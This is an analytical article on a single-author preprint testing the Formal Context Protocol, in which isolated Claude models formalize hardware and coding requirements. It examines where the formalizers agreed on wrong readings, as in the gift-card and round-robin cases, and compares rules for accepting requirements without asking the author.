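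The tool couldn't have processed the dialysis requirements, because its logic has no numbers and can't express a flow of 200 mL/min. Grammar also wouldn't determine whether "in the range of 0 to 200" includes 200, whether "parameter" means the fluid or the setting, or what "final expense" covers, because those ambiguities are in the meanings of the words. Repeated translation can reveal some of them, as it did with the air detector, if the translations don't all use the same meaning.

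## When two isolated AI formalizers agree and are wrong

Shashank's tests of the Formal Context Protocol (FCP) are probably the most direct measurement so far of what two isolated AI formalizers miss, because they include reference readings. The formalizers agreed on a wrong reading in three tasks, and in one of these the protocol then certified three programs that violated the reference.

### Comparing readings in context

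In FCP, a language model called the decomposer splits a request into single requirements and flags phrases as ambiguous. Two other models act as formalizers, without access to the finished system or each other's work. Solvers and ordinary programs do everything else.

All the models in the tests were Anthropic's Claude models. Shashank prepared a reference reading of each requirement and used it only for scoring. He validated these readings by proving them on correct designs and confirming that they detected every planted defect.

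A formalization in FCP has two parts: assumptions about the system's surroundings, and a property that must hold as long as the assumptions have held. The comparison has to cover both. One of the hardware designs was a buffer that releases data items in the order they arrived. Under its specification, users must not add an item while the buffer is full, and one formalizer turned this rule into an assumption. That formalizer's properties therefore did not restrict what a full buffer does when it receives another item. An early version of FCP pooled the two formalizers' assumptions before comparing their properties. This removed the case from both sides and hid the difference, so FCP certified four violated requirements. Comparing each property together with its own assumptions fixed the problem.

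FCP also compares readings in context, meaning only on behaviours that satisfy all the other requirements as both formalizers read them. In a task about a shop's checkout function, for example, one reading might specify the price for every call, while another specifies it only for calls that return a result. A solver can distinguish them with a call that ends in an error. But if the other requirements don't allow that error, the two readings are equivalent in context.

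Context can also hide a real difference if both formalizers have misread one of the other requirements. FCP therefore relies on context only after proving that the system satisfies the requirements that make it up.

### Four hardware designs

The other three hardware designs were an arbiter (which decides which device may use a shared resource), a bridge that passes commands to a standard bus, and a two-port hub. Shashank planted contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications and made 28 faulty versions of the designs. Two formalizers worked on each design from Shashank's own list of requirements, so mistakes in splitting the text into requirements could not affect them.

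Of 98 formalizations, 44 matched the reference. All 98 were well-formed, so a syntax check would not have caught the errors in the other 54. Most of these errors concerned timing, conditions, or which of two contradictory sentences should prevail.

Models other than Claude have this problem too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was better than two other models at writing specifications that the tool accepted and that faulty programs failed, but only about a third of those specifications were correct. The models saw the faulty program as well as the requirement, and the program may have misled them.

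Shashank first tested certifying a requirement whenever a single formalizer's property passes. This rule certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%. One formalizer, working on the buffer, accounted for 30 of the 56. The full protocol certified none of the 244.

Shashank also inserted 161 faults into the reference readings, such as a missing condition or a deadline one cycle too late. Anyone trusting the altered readings would have certified a faulty design in 71 cases, whereas FCP flagged all 161. But many of these flags came from comparing the altered reading with one without the inserted fault, so the test doesn't show what happens when both formalizers make the same mistake.

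### Eleven agreements, two of them wrong

The two formalizers disagreed about 45 requirements and agreed about 11. Nine of the agreements matched the reference and two did not.

The two formalizers were wrong in 2 of the 11 cases where they agreed (18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%). This interval is too narrow, because both wrong agreements came from the same ambiguous sentence about the arbiter and so are not independent.

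The sentence was meant to describe true round robin, in which the device after the last one served gets the highest priority. Both formalizers took it to mean that the highest priority moves by one position each time. Suppose devices 0 to 3 share a resource, device 0 starts with the highest priority, and only devices 2 and 3 want to use the resource.

| Turn | True round robin | Priority moves by one |
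|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device 2 | Device 2 |
| 2 | Device 3 | Device 2 |
| 3 | Device 2 | Device 2 |
| 4 | Device 3 | Device 3 |

In this example, device 2 gets three turns for each of device 3's, which defeats the purpose of round robin. The mistake did not lead to a false certificate, partly because the formalizers' properties failed on a correct arbiter. They would have passed on an arbiter built with the same misreading. The decomposer had also flagged the sentence as ambiguous, so the sentence would have gone to the author anyway.

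The decomposers caught every planted defect, but they flagged between 73% and 95% of the requirements in each hardware specification, so an author would have had to check most of them.

The published counts don't quite match. Comparing 56 pairs requires 112 formalizations, but Shashank scored only 98. If those 98 formed 49 pairs and 11 pairs agreed, 38 would disagree instead of 45. Perhaps the two totals include different requirements.

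Taken at face value, the counts suggest that the formalizers seldom made identical mistakes. Four of the 54 wrong formalizations, or about 7%, matched the other formalizer's, compared with roughly 20% among the programmers who read the English specification in Korea. When the formalizers agreed, they were still wrong fairly often, because they seldom agreed on a correct formalization either. If each formalizer is right 45% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right about 20% of the time, or on 11 of 56 requirements, and the observed number was nine.

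*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) found little agreement in a different field. One model wrote a formal condition for the numerical entry criteria of a clinical trial, such as age limits, and another wrote a program that had to match it. On 96 trial descriptions, four combinations of models agreed between 14% and 59% of the time. The highest figure came from using the same model in both roles. One model was told to read the criteria literally and the other to follow the clinical intent, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Maji had no reference reading, so the experiment can't show how many of the agreements were correct.

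An earlier trial by Maji shows how easily a shared starting point can produce agreement. When both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, the program matched the condition on the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. FCP's hardware formalizers also shared a list of requirements, though they still had to interpret it. If they had had to find the requirements themselves, they might have agreed even less, and they could also have left out the same requirement.

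### Why every disagreement was a real error

Shashank reports that all 45 disagreements were real errors, but the definition of "real error" guarantees this result. A disagreement counts as a real error if at least one formalization differs from the reference, and two formalizations that differ from each other cannot both match it. The rate would be 100% even if both formalizers wrote formulas at random, so it does not support Shashank's conclusion that disagreement is a reliable signal.

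The result is almost logically certain. The exception is that two formalizers could have written correct properties and disagreed only in their assumptions, because Shashank scored the formalizations under the reference reading's assumptions but compared them with each other under the formalizers' own. Otherwise, a score below 100% would have pointed to a fault in the comparison.

At least one formalizer was wrong about each of 47 requirements, and the two disagreed about 45 of these, so comparison exposed 96% of the requirements with an error. This percentage is more informative and a better argument for comparing formalizations, because it could have been much lower.

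A departure from the reference may also be harmless because it concerns only behaviour that other requirements rule out, and asking an author about it then wastes their time. On every hardware design, most of the disputes disappeared when Shashank compared the readings in context, so many of the "real errors" were probably of this kind. In a test with instructions for a marketing email, two of the four disputes arose only for emails that broke some other instruction.

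The disagreement count also understated the errors in the email test. Two models separately labelled the sentences of three emails, for instance as stating a feature or a benefit. They disagreed on one of 189 decisions. On two others they agreed but did not match the reference labelling, and checking only the disagreement would have missed both.

### When to accept a requirement without asking

The author's time is limited, so the protocol needs a rule for accepting some requirements without review. Shashank tried five rules on the hardware designs. A rule that accepts more readings on correct designs leaves the author less work.

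| Rule for accepting a requirement | Readings accepted on correct designs, of 104 | Violations certified on faulty designs, of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| One formalizer's property passes | 92 | 56 |
| Both formalizers' properties pass | 77 | 10 |
| Readings equivalent in a minimal context, which also passes | 64 | 5 |
| Readings equivalent in the full context, and every other requirement passes under both readings | 31 | 0 |
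| Readings equivalent without any context | 7 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a second formalizer, even without checking whether the formulas are equivalent. Requiring both properties to pass removes 46 of the 56 false certificates and loses only 15 acceptances. Full-context comparison removes the remaining 10 but loses another 46 acceptances.

The minimal-context rule requires only enough context to make the two readings equivalent. Suppose the readings differ only when the buffer receives an item during a reset, and another requirement forbids that. The rule then requires a proof of only that requirement. It accepted 64 readings but certified five violations, and in four of them both formalizers were wrong.

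The full-context rule avoided these errors, probably because it in effect tests the whole design rather than detecting shared misreadings. To accept a requirement through full context, FCP must prove every other requirement under both readings. A faulty design can therefore receive a false certificate this way only if no property in either formalizer's set detects the fault. Faults usually affect more than one requirement, so misreading one requirement is less likely to matter.

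For the same reason, the rule is hard to satisfy. It added 24 acceptances to the strict rule's seven, and all 24 came from the bridge, the only design that satisfied every requirement under both formalizers' readings. On the other three designs, comparing in context didn't reduce the author's work.

Finding zero false certificates in 244 violations is also less conclusive than the sample size suggests. Even if the violations were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, and the uncertainty is larger because they came from only four designs.

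### Three models and nine contradictions

Shashank then gave three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) ten short coding requests, each with a planted contradiction. In the checkout task, shipping was free from $50, but adding items to the cart was never supposed to lower the total. With shipping, a $49.99 cart cost $54.98, while a $50.00 cart cost $50.00. Each model resolved this contradiction differently.

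In each of the other nine tasks, all three resolved it identically.

| Task | Contradictory rules | What all three programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Card masking | Show the last four digits; never show more than a quarter | Showed a quarter |
| Rate limiter | Allow attempts below the limit; refuse for 10 seconds after a refusal | Refused |
| Student pricing | Free shipping from $75; no change for non-students | Kept the $50 threshold for non-students |
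| Payment retry | Keep trying until the charge succeeds; at most three attempts | Stopped after three |
| File saving | Leave no temporary file; keep it if the last step fails | Kept it |
| Invoice | Round the discount per line; round it per order | Added up the discounts per line |
| Gift card | Add a $5 bonus to large loads; never exceed $500 | Counted the bonus toward the limit |
| Order placement | Undo the order if a booking fails; make at most four calls | Undid it, with a fifth call |
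| Loyalty points | Status depends on points; status never goes down | Kept the status |

In eight of the nine tasks, the three programs also gave the same answers on every input tested, up to 3.6 million calls. Comparing their outputs would have revealed no problem with those eight requests. (In the file-saving task, Opus's program also deleted old temporary files.)

If the two resolutions of each contradiction were equally attractive, three independent models would all choose the same one a quarter of the time, and would do so in all nine tasks about four times in a million. One resolution was clearly more attractive in most tasks. A programmer asked to keep trying a payment but to make at most three attempts would also stop after three. The models also came from one family, and the evidence on AI-written programs suggests that this makes matching choices more likely.

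The models mentioned the contradiction in 25 of the 30 summaries they wrote with their code, so these identical choices weren't simply misreadings. But they left this information out of the programs themselves, just as the programmers who coded the bankruptcy law left out their doubts. Reading the summaries would have revealed far more than comparing the outputs.

A solver can also find a contradiction without a second formalization, by searching for an input for which no output satisfies all the rules. It found all ten contradictions using the reference readings. It found nine using the formalizers' readings, before anyone had written any code.

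Shashank counts 33 violations in the programs and notes that every program passed the tests its own model had written. This is weaker evidence against such tests than it seems, because the setup guaranteed both outcomes. The reference readings were contradictory, so any program would have violated at least one of their requirements, and the models kept working until their tests passed. The more useful result is that FCP certified only three of the 33 violations, all in the gift-card task, the only one where the solver couldn't find the contradiction from the formalizers' readings.

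### The gift card

The gift-card program must add a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more. A card can't hold more than $500, and the program must raise an error "for a load that would take it over" this limit. The request doesn't specify whether the bonus is part of the load.

Suppose somebody loads $495.01 onto an empty card. Under the reference reading, which is literal, the rule applies only to the amount loaded. That amount is below $500, so the program must accept it and then add the bonus. This brings the balance to $500.01, which exceeds the limit, so on this reading the request contradicts itself.

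Both formalizers counted the bonus as part of the load. On their reading, the load would bring the balance to $500.01, so the program must reject it, and there is no contradiction.

| Load onto an empty card | Reference reading | Both formalizers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| $495.00 | Accept; balance $500.00 | Accept; balance $500.00 |
| $495.01 | Must accept, but the bonus breaks the limit | Reject |
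| $500.00 | Must accept, but the bonus breaks the limit | Reject |
| $500.01 | Reject | Reject |

All three code-writing models interpreted the rule as the formalizers did. The programs therefore satisfied both formalizations, and the formalizations were equivalent in context. FCP then proved that the programs satisfied both formalizers' versions of every requirement for call sequences of any length. The proofs were correct, but they did not establish whether the formalizers had understood the rule.

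As another safeguard, FCP never certifies a requirement that contains a flagged phrase. The decomposer had flagged the ambiguity in the requirement about the $500 limit. But the intended reading also determines which loads the program must accept, and the decomposer had not flagged the requirement about loads. FCP certified that requirement for all three programs, although all three violated it under the reference reading.

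It is debatable whether the formalizers were wrong. Their reading makes the rules consistent, and a shop might well prefer to reject the load. Shashank's literal reading makes the request impossible to satisfy. If a real author had agreed with the formalizers, the three certificates would have been correct. FCP's mistake was to certify the requirement without asking.

### A save that might not survive a power cut

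In the file-saving task, a program has to save a file so that a power cut can't destroy it. Python first collects the data in a buffer, a temporary store in the program's memory. Flushing the buffer passes the data to the operating system, and os.fsync then tells the operating system to write the data it has received to disk. A program that calls os.fsync without flushing first may leave some of the data in the buffer.

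The request required the program to call os.fsync. Both formalizers thought the program didn't have to flush the buffer first, and an example in the request supported that reading. The reference reading did require a flush.

Shashank had planted this fault in one version of the program. That version passed all the tests written by the three models and satisfied every requirement as the two formalizers read it. An engineer who knows how files work would add the flush without being told, and so might have caught the error that isolation and solvers missed. The decomposer had flagged the relevant phrase this time, and the fault didn't lead to a false certificate.

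### Asking for the reading nobody chose

After seeing the gift-card failure, Shashank added another isolated formalizer and told it to adopt the reading of the flagged phrase that no earlier formalizer had chosen. FCP compares its formalization with the first two and sends every requirement on which they differ to the author.

For the gift card, the new formalizer did not count the bonus toward the limit. Its formalization differed from the others on only two requirements, those about the limit and loads. FCP then withheld the three false certificates. In effect, the variant showed which other requirements depended on the flagged phrase.

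This differs from adding an ordinary third formalizer, which would probably have made the same choice as the first two. The variant only has to be a reading the author might have meant, even if nobody believes it is the better one.

There is evidence that models can often handle readings they don't report. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries. Once an ambiguous question explicitly stated a meaning they had missed, the models answered correctly for 49% to 66% of the missed meanings, depending on the model. A formalizer told which reading to adopt should therefore often succeed where an uninstructed one would miss that reading, but it may still fail on a third to a half of the missed readings.

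Others have tried similar methods outside formal verification. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) trains a separate model to supply the meanings that the first model left out. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, have one model write its interpretations in sequence, so that it can see the earlier ones. They found that this produces more varied interpretations than sampling the model in parallel. The sequential method gives up isolation on purpose, because a formalizer can't deliberately avoid repeating a reading it hasn't seen.

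Shashank then ran the method on all ten code tasks, with 20 more formalizers at a cost of $25. Before this, FCP had issued 90 certificates, three of them false. The variants removed all three but also held back 12 of the 87 correct ones, or four correct certificates for each false one. By comparison, when Amazon's policy checker required three translations to agree, it lost almost nine correct approvals for each wrong one it removed.

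Many of the 12 were held back unnecessarily. A variant that makes more assumptions than the other formalizations will differ from them on nearly every requirement, but usually by allowing more behaviours. A false certificate arises in the opposite case, when the intended reading forbids something the formalizers allow. Shashank therefore tried holding a requirement back only if the variant might reject a behaviour that a formalizer accepts. This still removed the three false certificates and held back only three correct ones.

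But Shashank wrote the narrower rule after seeing the results, and reviewers then found a flaw in a further version. A program can satisfy both formalizers and still violate another of the variant's rules, so comparing a requirement only in context isn't enough. The corrected rule also kept 84 of the 87 correct certificates and none of the false ones, but it needs testing on new tasks. All three false certificates came from a single task, so almost any rule that dealt with the gift card would have looked perfect.

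### Phrases that nobody flags

A formalizer is instructed to reinterpret a phrase only if the decomposer flags it, so a shared misreading of an unflagged phrase remains. For eight requirements across the code tasks, both formalizers accepted a behaviour that the reference rejected. A variant could reject such a behaviour for only five of them.

The decomposer is a language model from the same family as the formalizers, so it may overlook the same ambiguities. It did flag the misread phrase in the three tasks where the formalizers agreed on a wrong reading. But Shashank had planted ambiguities in the requests, and these may be easier to notice than those in ordinary documents. Flagging most phrases, as the decomposers did for the hardware, reduces the chance of missing an ambiguity but requires many more variants and questions.

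Even the automated version of FCP, which uses variants, gives its user many questions to answer. For the gift card request, which has six rules, it certified seven requirements, none falsely, and produced 24 questions. Shashank did not measure how long people would take to answer them or how often they would answer carelessly.

Telling a model to ask questions before writing code is much simpler than using FCP, and it worked well on short requests. Shashank took 20 programming problems, each with three rewritten versions that were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP finished reviewing 53 of these 60 rewrites and asked a solver-backed question about 34 of them. With only the instruction to ask first, the same model asked about 56 of the 60. It also asked about one of the 20 original problems, while FCP asked a solver-backed question about three of the 19 originals it reviewed. The solver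 adds a concrete example to the question, which helps the author answer, but it didn't help find more problems.

### Changing the notation or the direction

Another approach changes the notation instead of the reading. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have one model formalize a task in two artificial languages. They build the languages from pieces of the model's earlier formalizations so that the same specification has a different structure in each. A solver accepts the specification only if the two versions are equivalent.

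One of Dai and colleagues' tasks is to find the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, the model's most common formalization appeared eight times and wrongly allowed the answer −1 for every list. The correct formalization appeared five times, so choosing the most common one would have selected the error. With the two artificial languages, they obtained matching correct versions and accepted those instead. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher with their method than with the best of three other methods on one benchmark, and 42.9% higher on another.

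This approach should work best for errors in writing formulas, like those people make with temporal logic. It seems less likely to have helped with the gift card, since a model that treats the bonus as part of the load can do so in both languages.

A third approach needs no second formalization. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a formalization into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the English with the requirement. On specifications for Dafny programs, this caught 94.5% of the faulty ones, all of which had passed the verifier. The faults were deliberate changes, such as removing the last item of a list instead of the first. A tempting misreading of the requirement is harder to catch because the comparing model may share it.

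For the gift card, an accurate translation would read something like "reject the load if the balance, the load and any bonus add up to more than $500". A model might accept this as a fair paraphrase of the request, but the author would see the bonus mentioned and could decide whether it belonged there.

### How far the results reach

Shashank's study is a preprint by a single author, who designed the protocol, planted the defects, chose the reference readings and scored the results. The hardware specifications were between 45 and 86 lines long, and nine of the ten code tasks involved one function or class. Longer documents would give formalizers more chances to disagree, but also more background assumptions to share.

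Only Claude models took part, so the study can't show whether formalizers from different companies would have made the same three mistakes. Shashank relied on separate workspaces and instructions to keep the formalizers isolated, and did not enforce this with a sandbox.

The reference readings have a related weakness, because a model of the same family helped write them. If that model misread a requirement in the same way as both formalizers, the study counted their agreement as correct, so the nine correct agreements in the hardware tests are an upper limit. FCP found two errors in the reference readings: the hub reading left out a requirement, and the file-saving reading had a loophole. A solver can detect both kinds of error, but a misreading that produced a complete and consistent reference would have gone unnoticed. Finding one would have required a reference written by people who knew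 what the requirements were meant to say.
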